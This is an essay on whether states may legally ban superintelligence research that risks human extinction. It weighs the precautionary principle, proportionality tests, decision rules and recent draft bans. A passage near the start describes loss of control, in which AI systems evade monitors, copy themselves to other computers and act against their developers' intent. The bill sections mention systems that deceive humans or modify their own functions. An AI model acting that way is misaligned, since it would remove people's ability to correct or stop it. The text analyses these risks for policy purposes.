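# Whether States May Restrict Technology That Risks Human Extinction

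## The question and the two legal tests it turns on

Whether a state may forbid research that could end in human extinction is a question of both law and ethics, and a hypothetical case raises most of the issues. A company wants to build superintelligence because it expects such a system to find treatments for cancers and dementias that human researchers have failed to cure. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work, though legal texts define the word in other ways. The company's engineers admit they cannot rule out that the system would escape their control and kill everyone, though nobody has shown that it would. The country's government is considering a law that would ban the project. The company replies that it has harmed no one, and that people will die of those diseases while the ban lasts.

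Lawyers have two established tools for this kind of conflict. The precautionary principle concerns whether a government may act before anyone has proved a danger, and the proportionality test concerns how far it may go when it does act. Both developed in response to much smaller dangers, such as polluted air and infectious disease.

### Extinction risk and loss of control

Extinction risk is the chance that an activity leads to the death of all humans. It differs from the better-known "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a threat of either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call this a good working definition. Under it, an everlasting tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. If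 machines flourished after the last human died, that would be human extinction but might not be an existential catastrophe. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, divide a government's options into precautions beforehand and remedies afterwards, such as suits for damages. Only precautions can address extinction, because no claimant, defendant or court would remain afterwards.

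Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system whose actions matter to them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a product that misbehaves until someone switches it off does not qualify. It describes three conditions for this. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading monitors, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers. It must also have a propensity to use them that way, which could come from a person's instructions or from misalignment, a conflict between the system's behaviour and what its developers intended. Finally, someone must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Some experts find the worst outcomes, including extinction, plausible, while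 others dismiss them. The company's engineers fear loss of control and extinction together, but either could happen without the other. People might lose control of a system and survive in a marginal position, or someone in full control of a system might use it to build a weapon that killed everyone.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Bourguignon's *The precautionary principle* (2015), an analysis for the European Parliament, traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in German air-pollution law of the 1970s. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty"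 as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Extinction is certainly serious and irreversible, but the measures must be cost-effective, so a state may reject a precaution that costs too much for what it achieves. The text is also about the environment, so anyone who applies it to AI has to argue for the extension, as Druzin and colleagues do. Lawyers still dispute whether the principle binds states generally.

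There is no agreed version. Wiener and Rogers mention a catalogue of 19 interpretations and reduce them to three, and Bourguignon sorts them similarly.

On the weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, so the government in the example may not answer its critics by saying the danger is unproven. It may still leave the company alone for another reason, such as thinking a ban would not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar reading of the Rio text, as a rule that limits the arguments officials may use without telling them what to do. Wiener and Rogers consider the weak version true but say it offers little guidance, because full certainty never exists and officials who accept the rule still have to work out what to do.

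Under the permissive version, a government may restrict an activity on the basis of a credible but unproven threat alone, but does not have to. Wiener and Rogers illustrate this version with the opening of the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. The statement calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect. However, it says governments "should" take these measures, which is closer to a duty than a permission, so it does not fit the scheme neatly.

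On the strong version, uncertainty either requires the government to act or shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A government with a duty to act would do wrong by leaving the company alone. If the burden shifts instead, the company may not build until it has shown that its system is safe enough. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, gives the example of a firm that wants to build a plant near an environmentally fragile area. Regulators used to have to prove that the plant posed a meaningful danger before they could restrict it. With the burden shifted, the firm has to make the case that the plant is safe.

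Under a reversed burden, a developer has to meet only some threshold of proof, and the hard question is where to set it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the developer must prove safety beyond all doubt. The burden also affects who investigates. A company that must show safety has a reason to study the dangers of its product, which it may prefer not to do if it can proceed until somebody else proves harm. But Bourguignon reports that most writers treat a reversed burden as only one possible result of the principle, and that many think even the strictest reading does not dictate a particular measure such as a ban.

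Choosing between the versions means choosing which kind of error to risk. A false negative is a mistaken finding that a project will cause no harm, or only acceptable harm. In this case, officials let the project proceed and it kills everyone. A false positive is a mistaken finding of danger, which leads officials to ban a harmless project and leaves patients without its cures. The strong version does the most to prevent false negatives but accepts more false positives. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI policy an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

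### The proportionality test

A government that may act on an unproven danger still needs to know how severely it may act. Courts answer with the proportionality test, a four-step test of a measure that limits rights. Lord Reed gave an influential statement of it in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about Treasury measures that restricted a large Iranian bank's access to British financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the steps to a Canadian judgment of 1986, *R v Oakes*. A judge works through four questions:

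1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. Necessity: could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balance: does the good the measure does outweigh the severity of its effects on people's rights?

Lawyers often state the necessity step more strictly than Lord Reed does, asking whether a milder measure would achieve the aim *equally well*. His wording leaves room for a milder measure that achieves somewhat less. The difference is small for most dangers but could be decisive for extinction. If licensing would remove nine-tenths of the danger and a ban would remove all of it, the ban passes this step on the strict wording because licensing would not do equally well. On Lord Reed's wording, a judge would have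 to decide whether leaving one-tenth of the risk of extinction is an acceptable compromise.

*Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case about a quarantine order, illustrates the steps. The applicant was a man with HIV who had infected a sexual partner. In 1994 a county medical officer instructed him to tell partners about the infection, use condoms, avoid drinking so much that it impaired his judgment, and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments in two months. In February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into compulsory isolation in a hospital for up to three months, and the courts extended the order six months at a time until late 2001. He ran away repeatedly and spent years at large.

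Protecting others from a dangerous infection is a legitimate aim, and isolating a carrier is a suitable way to pursue it. Sweden lost because it had not shown that isolation was necessary. *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, a note on the ruling, explains that the government gave no examples of less severe measures it had shown to be insufficient, so the isolation violated the man's right to liberty. The note also reports the World Health Organization's view that compulsory isolation is a last resort, after all voluntary measures have failed.

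A state can also pass the test when it acts out of fear of infection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany imposed curfews and limits on private meetings, which applied to healthy people as well as sick ones. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) held these measures to the ordinary standards for restricting fundamental rights "in every respect", despite the emergency. The court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), reports that the complaints still failed. The comparison is limited because the courts and the rights at issue were different, but the rules for a whole population were upheld even though the order against one infectious man was not. A ban on superintelligence would not fail merely because it was sweeping.

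The precautionary principle and the proportionality test are closely linked. The European Commission's guidance of 2000, which Bourguignon summarises, requires precautionary measures to be proportional to the chosen level of protection, to be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to remain open to review as new data come in. A government could therefore be right to act on an unproven danger and still lose in court because its measure was too harsh.

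### Testing the ban or testing the project

Courts developed the proportionality test to examine what states do. Its four questions also make sense when applied to the company, but the answers are quite different.

| Step | Testing the ban | Testing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is preventing extinction important enough to limit freedom of research? | Is curing disease important enough to expose everyone to a risk of death? |
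| Suitability | Would a ban in this country lower the danger? | Would superintelligence actually produce the cures? |
| Necessity | Would a milder law, such as licensing, protect people well enough? | Would a safer method, such as narrower medical AI, find the cures well enough? |
| Balance | Does the protection outweigh the lost cures and lost freedom? | Do the expected cures outweigh the risk to people who never agreed to it? |

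Testing the ban is the familiar exercise, since the state, not a private company, normally answers for a breach of human rights. The project is tested indirectly, through the state's positive obligation, which is its duty to actively protect people's rights, including against private parties. *Look before you leap* (2023), a study of the human right to science, finds that this right can both constrain and require limits on research. Because the right protects scientific freedom, limits on research must have a basis in law, answer a pressing social need and be no more restrictive than necessary. The right also entitles people to protection from the harmful effects of science, which can oblige a state to impose limits that researchers resist.

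The law respects both curing disease and preventing extinction as aims, so the first step rarely settles anything. The necessity step depends much more on whether a judge is testing the ban or the project, because the alternatives are different. If the ban is being tested, the judge looks for less restrictive laws, and any workable one helps the company. Any workable alternative to the project hurts the company, because there the judge is looking for safer ways of doing medicine. Both the ban and the project might fail, since perhaps licensing would be enough without a ban, and narrower AI would be enough without superintelligence.

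The two directions should agree at the balancing step, and with perfect information they would. Let *p* be the probability that the project causes extinction, *L* the size of that loss, and *B* the value of everything a ban would forgo. The simplest comparison uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The same inequality then answers both questions, since the ban is justified if *p* × *L* is greater than *B* and the project is justified if it is smaller.

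Now suppose that nobody knows *p* and that credible estimates of it span a range. If the state has to prove its case, it must show that *p* × *L* exceeds *B* even at the lowest estimate. If the company has to prove its case, it must show that *p* × *L* is below *B* even at the highest. For example, if *L* is 1,000 times *B*, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. If the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss is a tenth of *B* at the lowest estimate, so the state cannot prove its case, and ten times *B* at the highest, so the company cannot prove its case either. On the same evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. People who reject this arithmetic because they think no number of cures could offset the death of everyone still have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough for their rule to apply.

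The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof, so adopting it means deciding in advance to test the project. Wiener and Rogers point out that regulation is a human activity too, so the same rule would oblige a government to prove its ban safe before passing it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version as paralysing. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, partly answers this objection by arguing that a version of the principle is usable only if it does not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. This requirement rules out versions that would block both the project and the ban, but it does not settle what the starting point should be. The company starts from a world where research is free unless a law forbids it, while the government's supporters start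 from one where nobody has yet put everyone's life at risk.

### Where the positions part

Five positions on the company's case have serious defenders. Some people hold that no research aim can justify a risk of extinction, and some lawyers hold that states are already legally bound to act against such a risk. Defenders of research answer that science and medicine can justify some risk, because people also die when research is delayed. Others appeal to defence because they fear what would happen if a hostile state built superintelligence first. Opponents of coercion, whether or not they like the project, deny that a government may forbid it on evidence this uncertain. The disagreement is about how strong the evidence of danger must be, whether limits short of a ban would protect people enough, who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone (including people not yet born), and how much harm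 the intervention itself could do.

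## The case that no research aim can justify a risk of extinction

Some opponents of the company's project refuse to weigh its cures against extinction at all. They think a government is wrong even to ask how many cured patients would make up for a small chance of killing everyone, and that bigger promised benefits should not change its decision. This is a stronger claim than that the danger is currently too high. Philosophers developed most of the arguments for it while thinking about climate change and genetically modified crops. Since 2025, campaigners and lawmakers have put a similar conclusion into draft laws, although some of them want something less absolute.

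### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), bases precaution on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Applied to every decision, this rule would be far too timid, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other is worth 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first is better because 6 is more than 5, even if the outcome worth 15 is almost certain.

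Gardiner avoids such results by borrowing conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. He thinks maximin is reasonable only where four things hold:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
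4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks the rule also fits the standard environmental cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, disputes that the rule fits these cases and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

The company's case can take the same form. Suppose, as before, that extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the cures are good, and that a world without the project has a value of zero.

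| | The system would be harmless | The system would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | +1 | −1,000 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 |

Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, so it favours the ban, whose worst outcome is 0, over the project, whose worst outcome is −1,000. Even if better cures raised the value of a harmless system to +500, the project's worst outcome would still be −1,000, and maximin would still favour the ban. The rule therefore suits someone who thinks no research aim can justify the risk.

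Minimax regret also supports a ban, even though it counts missed cures. Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in hindsight, and the rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The maximum regret is 1 for a ban, if the system would have been harmless, and 1,000 for allowing the system, if it proves deadly, so the government should ban it. The result holds whenever extinction is worse than the cures are good.

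Gardiner's conditions are harder to meet than this suggests. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and experts disagree too deeply about its probability for any single estimate to be reliable. But the condition that people care "relatively little" about the potential gains fails for people with dementia, who would benefit from a cure. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition as holding when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction may well be such an outcome, but then anyone who accepts the condition has already accepted the conclusion and hardly needs maximin. Gardiner's argument works best for people who find life without superintelligence acceptable while medicine advances by other means. It is weaker for patients who will die before those other means succeed.

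### Rules written for catastrophes

Daniel Steel, whose consistency requirement partly answered the charge that strong precaution is paralysing, treats the precautionary principle as a template rather than starting from maximin. The template has blanks for a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution: if an activity threatens this harm, and we know at least this much about the threat, take this precaution. Officials first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then look for the least demanding standard of knowledge that still gives consistent advice.

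Suppose the goal is that no human decision leads to extinction. If officials acted on every imaginable danger, they would fail Steel's consistency requirement, because the ban also carries an imaginable danger. An asteroid might arrive that only a superintelligence could have deflected. Officials therefore need a higher standard of knowledge. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a candidate standard, that society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead from it to catastrophe. This rule covers the project if loss of control is such a mechanism, but it does not cover the ban unless someone finds an equally plausible route from the ban to extinction.

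Steel also requires efficiency, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that a version of the principle consistently recommends. His principle would therefore favour licensing over prohibition if licensing met the safety target at lower cost.

Steel's case for acting early is partly historical. He finds that delays in responding to emerging threats have often led to serious and lasting harm, while supposed examples of excessive precaution mostly turn out to have been mild and easy to reverse. One was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This history is a good reason to correct for delay, but it gives weaker support to a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would be far more burdensome than a label.

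Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes a precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes, having given up on a single principle for all threats. Its eight conditions define a catastrophe, set how much officials must know before they act, and specify what makes a precaution appropriate. If a threat meets these conditions, officials have a duty to act. They must also assess how likely the harm is under different scenarios, how effective each available precaution would be, and who is responsible for taking it. A ban that only moved the company's project abroad would rate poorly on effectiveness.

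Sunstein, a leading critic of strong precaution, accepts a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Because he wants to correct the comparison of costs and benefits rather than abandon it, a large enough benefit could still outweigh the risk.

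### How small risks of ruin add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) do abandon the comparison in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They use "ruin" to mean a loss that can't be recovered, and compare humanity to a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can never return to the game. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms, but argue that a society should avoid global ruin whatever it has to give up to do so.

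Part of their case is simple probability. If each exposure carries the same independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take a risk of 1%:

| Times taken | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Taking a 1% risk of ruin 100 times gives a 63% chance of ruin, not the 100% that adding the percentages would suggest. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, the chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures. They argue that whatever makes one small risk look reasonable will make the next one look reasonable too. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

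The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the risk keeps recurring and does not shrink too fast. If the first risk were 1% and each later one were half the size of the one before, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2% however long the series went on. A 1% risk taken only once may also be far too high, but it is nowhere near certainty.

It is more realistic to assess the whole development path, meaning the sequence of research and engineering steps that leads to superintelligence, than to treat building it as a one-off, as the company might. If the company builds 20 increasingly powerful systems, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the path carries a risk of about 18%, even though the engineers never accepted more than 1% at a time. Rival companies would add to that risk. This point about cumulative risk seems to be the ruin argument's most useful contribution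 to the dispute, and it does not depend on treating every risk as inevitable.

The same arithmetic can also count against a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that other human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. After 11 years without it, the accumulated risk would exceed a one-off risk of 1%. Taleb and colleagues argue that the risk from natural hazards is practically zero because life has survived about 3 billion years of them, but this argument does not cover dangers people have only just invented.

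### From "irreversible" to "nothing can outweigh it"

Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which applies even if the risk is taken only once. They measure harm by how much it destroys and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as infinitely harmful. Any probability of extinction above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, and they take the possible gains to be finite, so no gain could balance the risk.

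The irreversibility of extinction is not enough to show that no research aim can justify risking it. Every death is irreversible, including the deaths of patients waiting for a cure, and governments still weigh deaths against other things when they set speed limits. The argument also has to treat the loss as infinite, which means counting an endless future. But Earth will not stay habitable forever, so the loss could be astronomically large and still finite. And if harms count over an endless future, benefits should too. A cure for dementia would help people in every later generation, so its value would also be infinite, and comparing the two infinities would not settle whether the research was worth the risk.

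Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes the expected loss infinite at any probability above zero. A ban that left a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would have the same expected loss as a project with a one-in-two chance, so comparing expected losses would give no reason to prefer the ban.

A better argument from irreversibility uses option value, an idea the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974. If a decision-maker may learn more later and one of the options cannot be undone, the reversible option has extra value because it keeps the choice open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's system would kill everyone, and that ten years of research would reveal whether it would. Assume, generously to the company, that extinction is only five times as bad as the cures are good. If the cures are worth 1, building now has an expected value of 0.9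 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting, and then building only if the system is safe, is worth 0.9 minus the value lost through delay. So waiting is better if the delay loses less than half the value of the cures, even though building now has a positive expected value.

A government has a strong reason to wait, because it can lift a ban later but cannot undo extinction. That reason no longer applies once the research has shown the system to be safe.

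Another moral argument does not depend on infinities. In work on climate change that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the philosopher Simon Caney holds that human rights are too fundamental to discount. If one course of action might plausibly violate them and another would not, we have to choose the other, however unlikely the violation is. Unlike the arithmetic, this argument takes into account that the company's project would, in the worst case, kill the patients it was meant to cure, along with billions of people who never had the disease. But Caney's argument requires an alternative that does not sacrifice anyone's rights, and the patients could say that a ban sacrifices theirs.

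### Tiny risks and realistic ones

In practice nobody treats a tiny risk of extinction as an absolute bar. International air travel spreads diseases quickly, so it presumably adds a little to the chance of a pandemic that nobody survives, but governments do not abolish it. As the philosopher Martin Peterson once stated it, the strict rule excludes any act with a chance above zero of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level is extinction, officials would have to exclude every option, including a ban on the research, because no policy reduces the chance to exactly zero.

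Defenders of precaution reply that the rule covers only realistic risks. Gardiner includes this limit in his conditions, and Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, finds that scholars who agree on little else agree that far-fetched threats do not warrant precaution. The philosopher David Resnik says that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based, for example, on its coherence, its explanatory power or an analogy with known cases. On his account, a plausible threat can still be very improbable.

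This keeps the rule from being absurd, but evidence now decides where the rule begins, and someone has to draw the line. No cure could justify a project on one side of it, while a good enough cure could justify a project on the other. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops on the side of ruin and call for severe limits on them, but leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary risk management. By their figures, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified in 2014. They would not accept humanity's survival since then as a reply, because in cases of ruin the evidence by definition arrives too late. They are right that survival so far proves little. Still, if no amount of experience could count against classifying a technology as a risk of ruin, its critics need very good theoretical reasons for classifying it that way.

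The threshold also has to apply to the whole development path. Otherwise a company could divide a realistic danger into steps that each look negligible.

So the absolute claim fails, but a conditional one holds. If extinction is a realistic possibility, nobody can estimate its probability reliably, and life without superintelligence is acceptable, a government can reasonably refuse to take the risk, however large the potential benefits.

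### The campaign for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has a simpler argument for prohibition. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If extinction is the likely result, the case against building it needs only ordinary expected value, not maximin or infinite losses. Many experts reject their estimate of the risk.

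In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Because the members would not trust each other, they would track advanced chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. They would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and could take protective action against states that endangered the others. People could keep using existing AI applications. The halt is meant to last until development can proceed safely, so even MIRI is not proposing a ban that could never be lifted.

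The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has a similar structure. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised it, and the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is close to the option-value argument, but it also allows the public to reject the technology even if scientists agree that it is safe.

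### The American bill

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He announced his plan on 3 September, and he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

The ban would be permanent. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers any system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower threshold that included systems that only matched humans across a broad range of tasks. Either definition might cover systems that threaten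 nobody.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

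According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

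Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He evidently thinks that much of what medicine needs from AI doesn't require superintelligence, and Gardiner's argument depends on that assumption. Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). His reasoning follows maximin, since he accepts that superintelligence could go very well and still opposes taking the risk.

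The bill was never likely to pass. Republicans controlled Congress, and Trump told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised them but called for "a more measured approach".

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the bill would also monitor and restrict the precursors of such systems and commit the country to leading negotiations on an international agreement.

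ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or other relevant authorities. The definition does not depend on matching human intelligence, so a brilliant medical system without these abilities would be legal. This is narrower than the American definition and closer to the danger that is supposed to justify the ban, but an inspector would have to establish whether a system had these abilities before it used them.

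ControlAI had been building support for some time, and Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians back its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. He and the group had earlier proposed amending another bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the ban and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

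The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was still "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Ministers prefer to rely on existing regulators, advised on emerging risks by the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had introduced no such bill more than a year after the election.

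The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November 2026. Neither his bill nor the American one had become law by early December.

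## The case that states are legally bound to act

British ministers turned down Sobel's bill as if the decision were entirely theirs. Some lawyers think that international law has already made part of it for them. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states must regulate AI because of the risk of extinction, although they find no treaty that deals with that risk specifically. Their argument makes four claims:

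1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds even states that never joined a treaty containing it.
2. It covers grave and uncertain dangers to people, not only damage to the environment.
3. It obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, and this duty includes precaution.

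If these claims are all right, a government that lets the company build superintelligence without any regulation is already breaking international law. The claim about the right to life seems the strongest, and it can support much of the case without the others.

### Whether precaution binds every state

International law binds a state through the treaties it has joined, through custom (consistent practice that states accept as law) and through general principles. Some treaties, such as the 2000 Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, expressly require precaution. None of them covers superintelligence, so Druzin and colleagues need a rule from custom or general principles.

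The best judicial support for a duty to act comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2011 its seabed chamber saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2024 the full tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, and that "scientific certainty is not required".

However, a trend towards custom does not make the precautionary principle customary law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruling on European restrictions on biotech products noted that lawyers were still debating the principle's status and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The German international lawyer Silja Voeneky concluded in *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights* (2015) that precaution is binding only in specific areas of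 environmental law and is not a general principle that would require states to reduce existential risks.

The International Court of Justice added some support in July 2025, in its advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It treated the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting other rules, such as the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This helps Druzin and colleagues only where there is another duty to interpret, and outside environmental law they have to find that duty in the right to life.

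### From pollution to superintelligence

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle extends beyond the environment, citing examples from public health. Treaties on dangerous chemicals take a precautionary approach, and a WTO agreement lets members adopt provisional food-safety measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The European Union's General Court has extended the principle to health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues also cite the Rio Declaration, which put human beings "at the centre of concerns" about sustainable development, and its 1972 predecessor, the Stockholm Declaration, which mentioned the right to life. In their view, precaution was always about protecting people, so it ought to apply to a technology that might kill them.

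The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst disagreed in 2007, writing that in general international law the precautionary principle's reach "is restricted to the environment". In a 1998 dispute about hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law.

The historical argument is weak, because nearly all safety law exists to protect people, and sharing that purpose is not enough to extend a rule about one danger to another. The health examples are better evidence, but European Union law binds only the Union and its members, and the food-safety agreement permits governments to act without requiring them to. These examples show that states can extend precaution when they choose to, but they do not show that states have extended it to AI.

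### Whether states must act or merely may

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, but turning this into a duty to act requires a further argument. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought that precaution could amount to such a duty. The seabed chamber partly supported this view in its advice on states that sponsor private mining companies, where it connected precaution with due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care. A sponsoring state breaches that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

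The seabed case is a good analogy for the company's project because in both, a state supervises a private business whose dangers nobody fully understands. Trouwborst also thinks states must act on reasonable grounds for concern, but only about the environment. Other authorities treat precaution as permission to act. The international lawyer James Crawford says the principle can imply that regulation "is justified" when the evidence about a risk is unclear. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on the minority view of qualified scientists.

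Even a permission to act would help a government that wanted to. If it banned superintelligence and another country complained that the ban restricted trade, the government could defend the ban without first proving that most experts expected a catastrophe. But campaigners could not use the permission to force an unwilling government to act.

Druzin and colleagues want to go further and make AI developers prove that their systems are safe. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. They still argue for reversing it, drawing on Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, where he pointed out that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is often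 true of AI companies. However, Druzin and colleagues apply the rule to placing products on the market. A superintelligence might escape while the company was still training or testing it, so a rule meant to prevent loss of control would have to apply much earlier.

### What the right to life adds

The right to life has a firmer legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 parties, protects it, as do the European and American human rights conventions. The right is best known for forbidding states to kill people arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues argue that research, medicine and defence could never justify AI development if it ended in loss of control and extinction. They are surely right about that outcome, but a government has to decide while extinction is only a possibility.

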